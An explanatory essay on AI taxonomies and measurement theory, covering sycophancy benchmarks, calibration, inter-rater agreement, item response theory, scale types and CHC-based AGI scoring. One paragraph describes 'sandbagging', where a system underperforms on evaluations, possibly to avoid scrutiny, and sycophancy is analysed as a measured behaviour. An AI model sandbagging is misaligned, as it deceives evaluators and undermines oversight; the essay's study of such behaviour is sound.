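# Taxonomies of AI capability, behaviour and risk, and how measurement can test them

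## What it means to test a taxonomy against data

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning things to them, often in several levels. Academic researchers, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and regulators have written many taxonomies of AI. Some classify what AI systems can do, and others classify how the systems behave or what harm they cause. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 taxonomies of AI risk, with 1,725 entries between them.

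The taxonomies rarely match. In one, "privacy" refers to models leaking sensitive details from their training data, and in another it refers to freedom from government surveillance. Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy when people assume two things are the same because they share a name. Other taxonomies use different words for the same problem, which can lead to the jangle fallacy of assuming that one thing is two because it has two names.

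Sycophancy, roughly a model's tendency to please its user even when that makes it less accurate or candid, is a good case of jingle. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the label applied to behaviours ranging from giving in to a user's false claim to praising the user too warmly. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for sycophancy can therefore produce opposite rankings. SycEval, which tests whether a model changes its factual answers when the user objects, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. ELEPHANT, which looks for excessive validation in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. Some of the reversal may come from differences in the models tested, but the two benchmarks plainly measure different behaviour. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had changed GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy. GPT-5 was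 still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, but that doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's report. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though they agreed much less about which behaviours are sycophantic.

The term "hallucination", the usual word for false or invented statements that a model presents as fact, is an example of jangle. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) points to a similar concept in psychology called "confabulation", so anyone who searches the literature for one word will miss work on the other. "Hallucination" is also an example of jingle, because AI researchers have competing definitions of it, as *Rigor in AI* (2025) notes. Even the names of the fallacies are used inconsistently. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on the measurement of social concepts in text,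 uses "jangle" for papers that track different things under one label, which is usually called jingle.

The term "systemic risk" has several definitions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "systemic risks" for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". They point out that the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which comes close to excluding the risks their own definition covers. In finance, the term refers to failures that cascade until they destabilise the whole financial system. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, add that the EU's Digital Services Act lists kinds of systemic risk without defining the term. A company that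 reports a low systemic risk therefore tells its readers very little unless it also states which definition it used.

### The basic terms

An ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they relate. An ontology of AI incidents might include models, systems that contain models, users and injured parties, and might require every incident to link a system to an injured party. A taxonomy is a part of an ontology that sorts the members of one kind, such as incidents, into classes. Two taxonomies may differ only in where they draw the boundaries between classes. They may also sort different things. If one sorts models and the other sorts uses of models, data can't reconcile them until someone notices the difference.

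Most of what people want to know about an AI system cannot be observed directly. Reasoning ability, for example, is a construct, a property that investigators infer from observations such as answers to test questions. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) raises the danger of reification, which is treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Benchmarks have a poor record on construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of their concept or no definition, and a little under half had no reported validation.

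Capabilities and propensities are two kinds of construct that recur throughout the field. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Formally, they differ in how they relate to success. A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and more of it never lowers the chance of success, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. Both do worse on average than a more moderate system that tries for the $30, though all three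 may be equally good at arithmetic.

The words "when it tries" matter because a system may perform below its capabilities on an evaluation, possibly to avoid scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues call this "sandbagging". A system that sandbags scores low because of a propensity, so an evaluator who reads the score as a measure of capability will underestimate what the system can do.

Harm is damage done. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives these definitions of hazard and risk as standard in safety engineering. If a chatbot sometimes misstates the dose of a medicine, that fault is a hazard from the day of release. If a patient takes the wrong dose and falls ill, the illness is a harm. The risk depends on how often the fault occurs, how often anyone acts on the answer and how dangerous the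 medicine is. The same fault may therefore carry a small risk among pharmacists who check every dose and a large one among worried parents at night. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), AI authors often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Nobody can rank a list that mixes hazards with risks, because a hazard has no probability of harm until someone describes the setting.

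### Calibration

The phrase "calibratable taxonomy of AI phenomena" comes from *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, July 2025). This short paper outlines a programme for a formal theory of AI measurement, which could lead to such a taxonomy among other results. Perrier does not build the taxonomy and leaves the fuller treatment to later work.

In metrology, the science of measurement, calibration has a stricter meaning than the everyday one of adjusting an instrument. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, produced by an international committee called the JCGM, defines it as a two-step operation. The first step establishes, under specified conditions, how an instrument's indications relate to the values that measurement standards provide, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses this information to establish how to obtain a measurement result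 from an indication.

A thermometer might read 2 in melting ice, which is at 0 °C, and 98 in boiling water at normal pressure, which is at 100 °C. Comparing readings with known temperatures is the first step of calibration, and people often mistake it for the whole. The second step is to use that comparison to convert readings into temperatures. If we assume the liquid expands evenly between the two points, each true degree moves the reading by 0.96, so the temperature is the reading minus 2, divided by 0.96. A reading of 26 means 25 °C and a reading of 74 means 75 °C. If the readings are good only to half a degree, the results carry an uncertainty of about that size. The thermometer is unchanged and still inaccurate, but its readings can now be corrected. The relation between readings and temperatures can also be given as a curve, a table or a simple correction, according to CF Metrologie's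 *What is a calibration?*, which reproduces the vocabulary's notes.

A thermometer can be calibrated against melting ice, but there is no comparable reference point for deception or reasoning. The nearest substitute is a set of cases whose category everyone already accepts, and contested categories have few of these. Calibrating a thermometer also assumes that temperature exists, whereas testing a taxonomy may lead its makers to move a category's boundary, split the category or drop it. The word "calibratable" is therefore partly a metaphor when applied to a taxonomy. It means that people can check the categories against measurements and correct them when they fail.

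### Four checks

Applying the same four checks, described below, to each taxonomy helps in comparing ones as different as a list of mental abilities and a legal schedule. No standards body has issued the checks in this form, but psychologists have long used something like each one.

1. Agreement: independent raters put the same item in the same category.
2. Separation: the categories come apart in data, so that measures of one agree with each other better than they agree with measures of its neighbours.
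3. Prediction: knowing an item's category helps to forecast new observations, ones that nobody used in drawing up the categories.
4. Survival: the categories still work on new models and new tests.

A taxonomy can do very well on one test and still be useless. If raters sorted AI models by the number of letters in their names, they would agree perfectly, but the categories would predict almost nothing.

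### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Suppose two raters each label 100 incidents as "misuse" or "accident", with this result:

| | Rater B: misuse | Rater B: accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: misuse | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater A: accident | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 incidents, so raw agreement is 0.70. Each of them says "misuse" 55% of the time. If they did so without looking at the incidents, they would both say "misuse" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of cases and both say "accident" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, which makes a chance agreement of 0.505. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

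κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 70% agreement is therefore weaker than it looks, at a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The correction for chance matters most when one category is much larger than the other. Suppose each rater labels 95 of 100 cases "misuse" and the other five "accident", and they agree on 91 cases of misuse and one accident. Raw agreement is 0.92, but chance alone would give 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.16. Nearly all their agreement is on the common category, and they hardly agree on the rare one, which may be the one that matters.

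For this reason, a percentage of agreement is hard to interpret on its own. In their sycophancy review, Ye and colleagues report 88.3% agreement between two authors who independently assigned the 70 papers to the eight cells of the taxonomy. If that figure counts one yes-or-no decision for each paper and cell, we can roughly correct it for chance. The published assignments fill 130 of the 560 slots, or 23%. Two raters who ticked that share of slots at random would agree about 64% of the time, which puts kappa near 0.67, a decent result but less impressive than 88.3% sounds.

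Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because raters who share a mistaken rule will agree with each other. The same is presumably true of two copies of the same language model.

### Separation: latent variables and factors

A latent variable is a quantity that analysts don't observe directly but infer, using a statistical model, from things they do observe. Capabilities and propensities are latent variables. A factor is a latent variable that analysts infer from how scores on different tests rise and fall together.

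In the simplest case, each test score combines one common factor with something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If two tests share only that factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. An analyst estimates the loadings by finding the values that best fit the observed correlations. If algebra and geometry scores rise and fall together across many AI systems, and so do French and German scores, but neither pair predicts the other well, then two factors will fit the data and one will not. The data then support treating "mathematics" and "languages" as distinct. The analyst has to name the factors, because the statistical method does not, and this is another point at which jingle can occur.

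The rubric for judging studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers whether results agree with other measures of the same construct and whether the evaluation separates that construct from related ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy. Such evidence is scarce. *The Proxy Presumption* examines 17 influential papers that propose measures of social concepts in text. One established agreement with an independent instrument, twelve did so partially and four did not.

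Researchers sometimes separate two categories before they have evidence that the two differ. Romero and colleagues distinguish "achievement", a value that treats socially recognised success as important, from "need for achievement", a drive to meet a standard of excellence in one's own performance. Psychologists have reasons to separate the two in humans, but Romero and colleagues write that it "remains to be shown" whether the distinction holds for AI systems. If the two measures move together in every model, the battery contains a jangle, meaning two names for the same thing.

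### Prediction: the item response curve

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* puts predictive validity first among an evaluator's concerns, and with some reason, since people mostly test AI systems in order to know what the systems will do next. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, turns a latent ability into a forecast. Its basic curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

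where P is the probability that a system succeeds on a test item, θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a, always positive, is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success depends on ability. Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and P is 0.5. With a = 1, a system one unit above the difficulty of an item succeeds 73% of the time and a system one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. With a = 2 the figures are 88% and 12%, and as a grows the curve approaches a step. The curve never falls as θ rises, which suits capabilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues needed a different shape for propensities.

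Analysts usually estimate abilities and difficulties together, from a table of which systems passed which items. The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any forecast. Abilities from two separate analyses therefore can't be compared until shared items or systems link their scales.

Researchers can test a category such as "reasoning" by estimating a system's ability on one set of reasoning items, using that estimate to forecast its score on new reasoning items of known difficulty and discrimination, and comparing the forecast with the result. If the forecast score is 73%, the system scores 50%, and the gap is too large to be chance, the ability estimate may be off. The new items may also call on some other ability, in which case "reasoning" was too broad a category.

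### Survival

A forecast that works this year may fail on next year's models. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* warns that changing the test subjects, the surroundings or even a seemingly minor experimental detail can drastically affect whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A category that fits systems that only answer questions may be a poor fit for systems that act on their own.

Legal categories need somewhat different treatment. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which found 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes definitions for building, studying and regulating the technology. A regulator may reasonably prefer a line that officials can apply without argument, even if the data show no natural break there. But the line is a proxy for some goal, and it can serve that goal less well as the technology changes. LawAI's example is the category of "high-performance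 computer" in United States export controls of the 1990s, which began at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became steadily less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries.

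## What measurement theory requires of AI categories

A number computed about an AI system doesn't necessarily measure anything. Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent a property, and what we can then infer about the property from them. Perrier proposes to build such a theory for AI from the representational theory of measurement, measure theory (a branch of mathematics), and the working methods of metrology and psychometrics (mental testing). The fuller treatment that Perrier promised doesn't seem to have appeared yet, though others have since done related formal work.

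### From an order to a number

Representational theory begins with comparisons and only later brings in numbers. Take a set of AI systems and the relation "is at least as capable as, on these tasks", written ≽. Measuring capability then means finding a function φ (phi) that assigns each system a number so that

a ≽ b if and only if φ(a) ≥ φ(b)

The numbers assigned to systems must preserve their order of capability. (The formulas in Perrier's paper have one of the two signs backwards.) For a finite set of systems, such numbers exist exactly when the relation "at least as capable as" is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two systems, at least one is at least as capable as the other. It is transitive if, whenever a is at least as capable as b, and b as c, a is also at least as capable as c. When both conditions hold, we can score each system by counting the systems it equals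 or beats. Both conditions are claims about the systems, and test results can refute them.

Many different functions preserve the same order. If all we know is that three models rank third, second and first, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 do no better than 1, 10 and 500. "The gaps are equal" is true of the first set and false of the second, so it describes the numbers and not the models. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes that leave their meaning intact, and Perrier gives AI examples of his four types:

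| Scale | Permitted changes | AI example | Supports claims about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Type of architecture | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Rank on a leaderboard | More or less |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Ability in an item response model | How gaps compare |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Training time, energy use, parameter count | How many times as much |

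A plain list of categories is a nominal scale, and a list of severity levels is an ordinal one. A rule that restricts any model above some threshold needs only an ordinal scale. The claim that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, and the claim that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

Even averaging scores requires more than knowing their order. Suppose model A scores 4 and 81 on two tests, and model B scores 36 on both. A has the higher average, 42.5 to 36. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, their square roots represent the results just as well, but then B has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. Averaging test scores for a leaderboard therefore means assuming that a point is worth the same on every test and at every score level.

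### What to measure, and in which layer

Perrier follows the physicist Norman Campbell in separating direct from indirect measurement. An engineer can read a chip's voltage or energy use directly off an instrument. A researcher can also read a model's weights directly, though the readings alone reveal little about what the model can do. Success rates and user ratings are indirect measures when they serve as evidence of something else, such as capability. The mix of the two changes across the five layers into which Perrier divides an AI system:

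1. Physical: circuits, voltage, power supply.
2. Systems: operating systems and compilers, with measures such as delay and throughput.
3. Algorithm or model: weights, gradients, decision rules.
4. Task or behaviour: answers, recommendations and actions.
5. Contextual or emergent: cooperation between agents, or alignment with human values.

Engineering standards already cover most of the physical layer, while the contextual layer depends almost entirely on inference. Separating the layers also helps to catch jingle, the use of one name for different things. "Reliability" might mean that a server stays up, which belongs to the systems layer, or that a model gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, which belongs to the behaviour layer.

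Evaluators also need to say which system they measured. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) point out that a base model may be able to produce harmful content that filters block in the finished product. They compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the glass and the box together are a different object.

To force such choices into the open, Perrier suggests that anyone who makes a measurement claim should declare four things: the empirical system (the things compared and the relation between them), the number system, the map from one to the other, and the permitted transformations of the numbers. For arithmetic, an evaluator might declare

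- two named models with fixed settings, ordered by how many of 500 sums they get right;
- the real numbers with their usual order;
- the share of correct answers as the map;
- any strictly increasing transformation.

Under that declaration, a model that gets 80% of these sums right is better at them than a model that gets 40%. The evaluator can't call it "twice as capable", because squaring the scores is also permitted and would make it four times as capable. If the evaluator had permitted only multiplying the scores by a constant, "twice as many correct answers" would be a valid claim, but about answers rather than an underlying ability.

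Perrier also defines an "AI observable" as a measurable function from the possible states of an AI system to numbers. Roughly, this means that for any range of values, it must be possible to distinguish the states that give values in that range from the states that don't. The definition therefore requires an ontology that specifies the possible states. A term like "understanding" can't be used in this scheme until someone specifies a procedure for observing it.

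### When no single number will do

Suppose three models rank as follows on three tasks:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

If "more capable" means "better on most of the tasks", it may be impossible to rank AI systems by a single capability score φ. For example, system A could beat B on tasks 1 and 3, B could beat C on tasks 1 and 2, and C could beat A on tasks 2 and 3. The scores would then have to satisfy φ(A) > φ(B) > φ(C) > φ(A), which no numbers can do. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. Repeating the tests wouldn't help, because the contradiction comes from the definition of "more capable" rather than from noisy data.

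A leaderboard would hide the cycle, since averages always produce an order. Here the average ranks are tied at 2. Average scores would probably produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the size of the gaps on each task, which again requires the assumption about equal points.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* gives the example of a chess system that can defeat a world champion and lose to an amateur. The champion would presumably beat the amateur, so this is a cycle too. Cycles are probably rare between AI models of very different strength. They are more likely among close rivals, the ones people most want to rank.

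One solution is a partial order, which gives up completeness. A model counts as at least as capable as another only if it does at least as well on every task. A, B and C are then incomparable, but an older model D that came last on all three tasks ranks below each of them. Under this rule, most closely matched models can't be ranked. If two models are evenly matched and each task is an independent coin toss, the chance that one of them wins every task is 25% with three tasks and only 0.2% with ten.

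Results also vary from run to run, so Perrier suggests comparing whole distributions of results. *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (2025) proposes axioms for an index built on such distributions. Under one axiom, the index must not fall when a system's results change in a way that anyone who wants more success and dislikes variability would prefer, provided its performance becomes no more uneven and its costs don't rise. If the results improve but costs rise, the axiom doesn't apply, and the designer of the index has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Another axiom makes the index most sensitive near pass marks, which reflects a judgement about what matters rather than a fact about the systems.

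Additive conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964, can use comparisons to show which differences are equal, as well as to put things in order. It applies where two factors jointly affect a result. Suppose success depends on which model is used and how long it may work. If model B with 60 minutes does exactly as well as model A with 30, switching from B to A helps as much as the extra 30 minutes. If model C with 60 minutes also does exactly as well as B with 30, switching from C to B helps as much as those same 30 minutes. The comparisons therefore establish, without assuming it, that the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C.

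This works only if the effects of model and time are additive, which can be tested. If model A beats model B when both have ten minutes, A must also beat B when both have ten hours. A stricter test, double cancellation, uses three models and three time limits. If A with limit 2 does at least as well as B with limit 1, and B with limit 3 does at least as well as C with limit 2, then A with limit 3 must do at least as well as C with limit 1. This follows from writing each condition as an inequality between sums and adding the two, because B and limit 2 cancel. Real systems may well fail these tests, because some make good use of extra time and others waste it. Failure would count against treating "model quality" as one thing.

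### Whether a capability is real

Suppose two tests of reasoning rank the same two models in opposite orders. A realist holds that reasoning ability is a property the models have whether or not anyone tests them, so at least one of the tests is misleading. An operationalist holds that a concept is defined entirely by the procedure for measuring it, so the two tests measure different abilities and their rankings don't conflict. On that view, SycEval's and ELEPHANT's results for Gemini don't conflict either, because they come from different procedures.

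Operationalism keeps researchers honest about what they did, but it also means that a test can never be wrong. If a developer trained a model on the answers to a test, an operationalist would have to say that the model's ability had really risen. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines attempts to make AI systems misbehave, argues that applying the same procedure to two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A strict operationalist could hardly accept this. Strict operationalism also yields a new category for every benchmark, so its taxonomy would be little more than a list of benchmarks.

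Voudouris and colleagues give a realist account, in which capabilities and propensities are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. They imagine measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight crude indicators: unlabelled tubes of liquid, a piece of chocolate, and a hand that may flinch. Five of the eight respond, which gives the tea a temperature of "62.5%". This figure rises with heat, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be available, and a benchmark average has the same defect.

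The alternative proposed by Voudouris and colleagues has four steps. The evaluator defines the system, proposes which features of a task or situation drive the behaviour, measures those features independently of how the system performs, and then maps how the probability of the behaviour changes with them. For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve or surface instead of a score. The evaluator may have picked the wrong features, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of which ones matter.

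Perrier takes a middle position called "methodological realism", in which researchers assume that stable latent attributes exist, build measurements on that assumption, and treat consistent and predictive results as evidence that the attributes are real. This is a sensible working rule, but such results are weaker evidence than they seem. If developers always train coding and mathematics together, a single "technical ability" will fit the data very well and keep predicting well until someone trains a model in coding but not mathematics. Deliberately changing one skill and checking whether the other changes too is a better test than fitting more scores.

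### The argument over equal intervals

Charts of AI progress usually treat equal distances on the vertical axis as equal amounts of capability. Lewis (August 2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure justifies this. Some measures have good units, but of something other than capability.

Statistical models such as item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses many benchmarks into one score, convert success rates into ability through an assumed curve. On the standard logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% is the same step as going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the steps are 23 points and 15 points. The same results therefore show steady progress if the curve is logistic and a slowdown if it is a straight line. Lewis notes that the two fit almost equally well in Epoch's own comparison, where the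 logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and a clipped straight line explained 86.8%.

The other main target is the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Minutes have a true zero and equal units, but treating capability as proportional to them has a consequence that Lewis finds absurd. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so that single update would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measuring AI tasks in human time also assumes that tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that human and AI errors correlate, given a good proxy for difficulty. Such a correlation supports ranking tasks in the same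 order of difficulty for both, but not treating the steps between difficulty levels as equal.

The argument about curves is stronger than the argument about Opus, which relies on intuition. If we can reject a proposed interval by intuition, then capability isn't purely ordinal. Lewis concedes that people can roughly order large gaps, but replies that useful intervals need far more precision. Both points seem right. A rise from 50% to 73% is larger than one from 73% to 74% on any reasonable curve, so claims about very unequal jumps can be justified, but claims that a trend has a particular shape, such as "linear" or "exponential", mostly can't.

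The argument is weaker against narrow quantities. "The longest sum this model gets right 90% of the time" has a natural unit, the digit. Lewis could answer that each extra digit isn't an equal amount of arithmetical ability, but the measure seems sufficient for someone deciding whether to trust the model with invoices. This fits Lewis's own recommendation to argue about specifics wherever possible.

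Several replies under the post make similar points. One commenter observes that temperature scales also involved choices, and that engineers get by with models that predict the outcomes they need. Another says that the Epoch index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, so linear progress on the first is exponential progress on the second. On balance this supports Lewis, because it means there is no fact about which shape is the true one. A third likes revenue as a measure but notes that, if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would match the rest of gross world product in about three years, so extrapolation can be unsafe even on a ratio scale.

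Jeff Caruso's company Q16 is launching a quarterly assessment of AI by a panel. Instead of using a capability scale, its headline number, from 0 to 1, gives the panel's combined probability judgement about how near AI is to a defined threshold. Caruso admits that the definition of the threshold is open to the same doubts about construct validity.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) challenges Lewis most directly, because it claims to measure ability on a ratio scale in bits. Systems are given the start of a sequence and must continue it. An item's difficulty is the sum of two quantities. The first is the information content of the most probable hint that lets a small reference model find the continuation. The second is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes. For example, a hint to which the reference model gives a probability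 of 1 in 1,024 contributes 10 bits, and processing 4,096 tokens adds 12, for a difficulty of 22. Each further bit doubles the search effort. A system's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Across 51 items and twelve systems, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so the scale clearly captures something about how hard the items are for these systems.

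The claim to a ratio scale is more doubtful. Counting time in arithmetic operations instead of tokens would add roughly the same constant to every difficulty, which would preserve the intervals but change every ratio. The choice of reference model can also change the order of systems. The published curves put Claude Haiku 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at about 87 bits to 77, when Qwen3-14B is the reference, but put Flash-Lite ahead, 98 to 78, when Phi-4 is. The two references certified different, small sets of items, so this may be noise, but at present the order of those two systems is unsettled. The bits also measure search effort on sequences, not capability in general. Hernández-Orallo answers the complaint about assumed curves better than the complaint about measuring something else.

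### Choosing the categories

A measure can satisfy every formal requirement and still be pointless. For example, the number of letters in a model's name is a ratio scale. Measurement theory rules out some claims, such as that one model is "twice as capable" as another based only on a ranking, but someone still has to decide which properties are worth measuring.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that every reported score presupposes a theory of capability, and that evaluators should state theirs. The simplest theory is the average, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory drops that assumption. Cognitive diagnostic models describe a system by the skills it has or lacks. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, though these models allow for slips and lucky guesses. Bayesian networks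 add dependencies between skills. Response-time models also count speed, which for AI may reflect the hardware more than the ability.

All of these theories come from the study of humans and treat errors as random noise. AI systems violate that assumption, because rewording a question can shift their scores systematically. Jo and Wilson therefore added a term for wording and applied the first four theories to the same seven open models on eight tasks. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. But one model with equal accuracy on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on one of them, because its questions were easier.

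The skill-based theories gave different explanations for why AI models failed. In the diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The researchers chose to include a further skill, "world knowledge", in the Bayesian network. That skill explained part of the poor performance, and the estimates of the AI models' social reasoning were markedly higher.

Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators would record what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they modelled, and whether their conclusions hold under other theories. They consider the objection that benchmarks are only engineering tools, for which speed matters more than interpretation, and reply that even a rough tool relies on assumptions about what counts as noise. The objection is reasonable when a company is choosing between two versions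 of a model, but much weaker when the score is used to support a public claim that models lack social reasoning.

An experiment might show whether "world knowledge" deserves to be a separate category, which can't be determined from the card or the mathematics. Evaluators could give the models the relevant facts about each film and rerun the recommendation task. If scores rose sharply, missing knowledge was probably the problem, and if they barely moved, poor social reasoning would be a more likely explanation.

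## Capability lists that experts adapt from human psychology

Psychologists have spent more than a century sorting human mental abilities, and several groups have borrowed their categories for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses them because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks.) The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, gives more practical reasons in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*: a modern economy contains thousands of work tasks but draws on only a few basic abilities, officials understand comparisons with people more easily than benchmark scores, and human abilities stay fairly fixed while benchmarks go out of date.

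These are good reasons to compare AI with people, but weaker reasons to think that AI abilities divide up in the same way as human ones.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The best-known classification of human abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has general intelligence at the top and broad abilities below it, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory and visual processing. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones. Reasoning, for example, includes induction.

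The evidence for CHC comes mainly from factor analysis of many people's scores on many tests. For a 1993 survey, Carroll reanalysed more than 460 such datasets and repeatedly found much the same broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Kevin McGrew, who did much to develop CHC, call it "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence". They add that almost all the major clinical intelligence tests moved towards the CHC design around the turn of the century. This supports CHC less than it seems to, because tests designed around the CHC abilities will tend to produce CHC factors. Psychologists also disagree about whether there is a general factor at the top of the hierarchy. Carroll believed there was, but Horn did not.

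All of this evidence concerns differences between people. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Almost every adult knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa, so a test of this would show almost nothing about how adults differ. An AI system might not know it, but a list of abilities based only on adult test scores would leave this ability out.

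### A percentage score for general intelligence

An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind graded AI against people without listing the abilities to compare. In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2024, first released in 2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rated systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A "Competent" system reaches at least the median of adults who have the relevant skill, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level below Competent, at "Emerging AGI", because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. The researchers acknowledged that nobody could classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks.

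Hendrycks and colleagues supply something closer to one. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", take ten domains from the CHC broad abilities, and give each domain ten points out of 100. These were their results in October 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
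| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now old, so their totals do not describe current systems, but the method is still of interest. Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want) are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. Adaptation means inferring an unstated rule from feedback, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person sorts cards and is told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation.

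People grade the systems by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, and they usually treat success on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. A grader can therefore switch to a better test when one appears, and a developer can't raise the score just by training on a fixed set of questions. But two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

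The total, like a leaderboard average, counts a point for speed the same as a point for mathematics, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it was 57% of the way to any particular goal. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% with zero for long-term memory storage and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. It is also unclear what a real well-educated adult would score. Many graduates would get one of the sample questions wrong, which asks for the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal 1.

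### DeepMind's plan for human baselines

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with people, and they propose to make such comparisons. Their framework, which Google DeepMind released in March 2026, has ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

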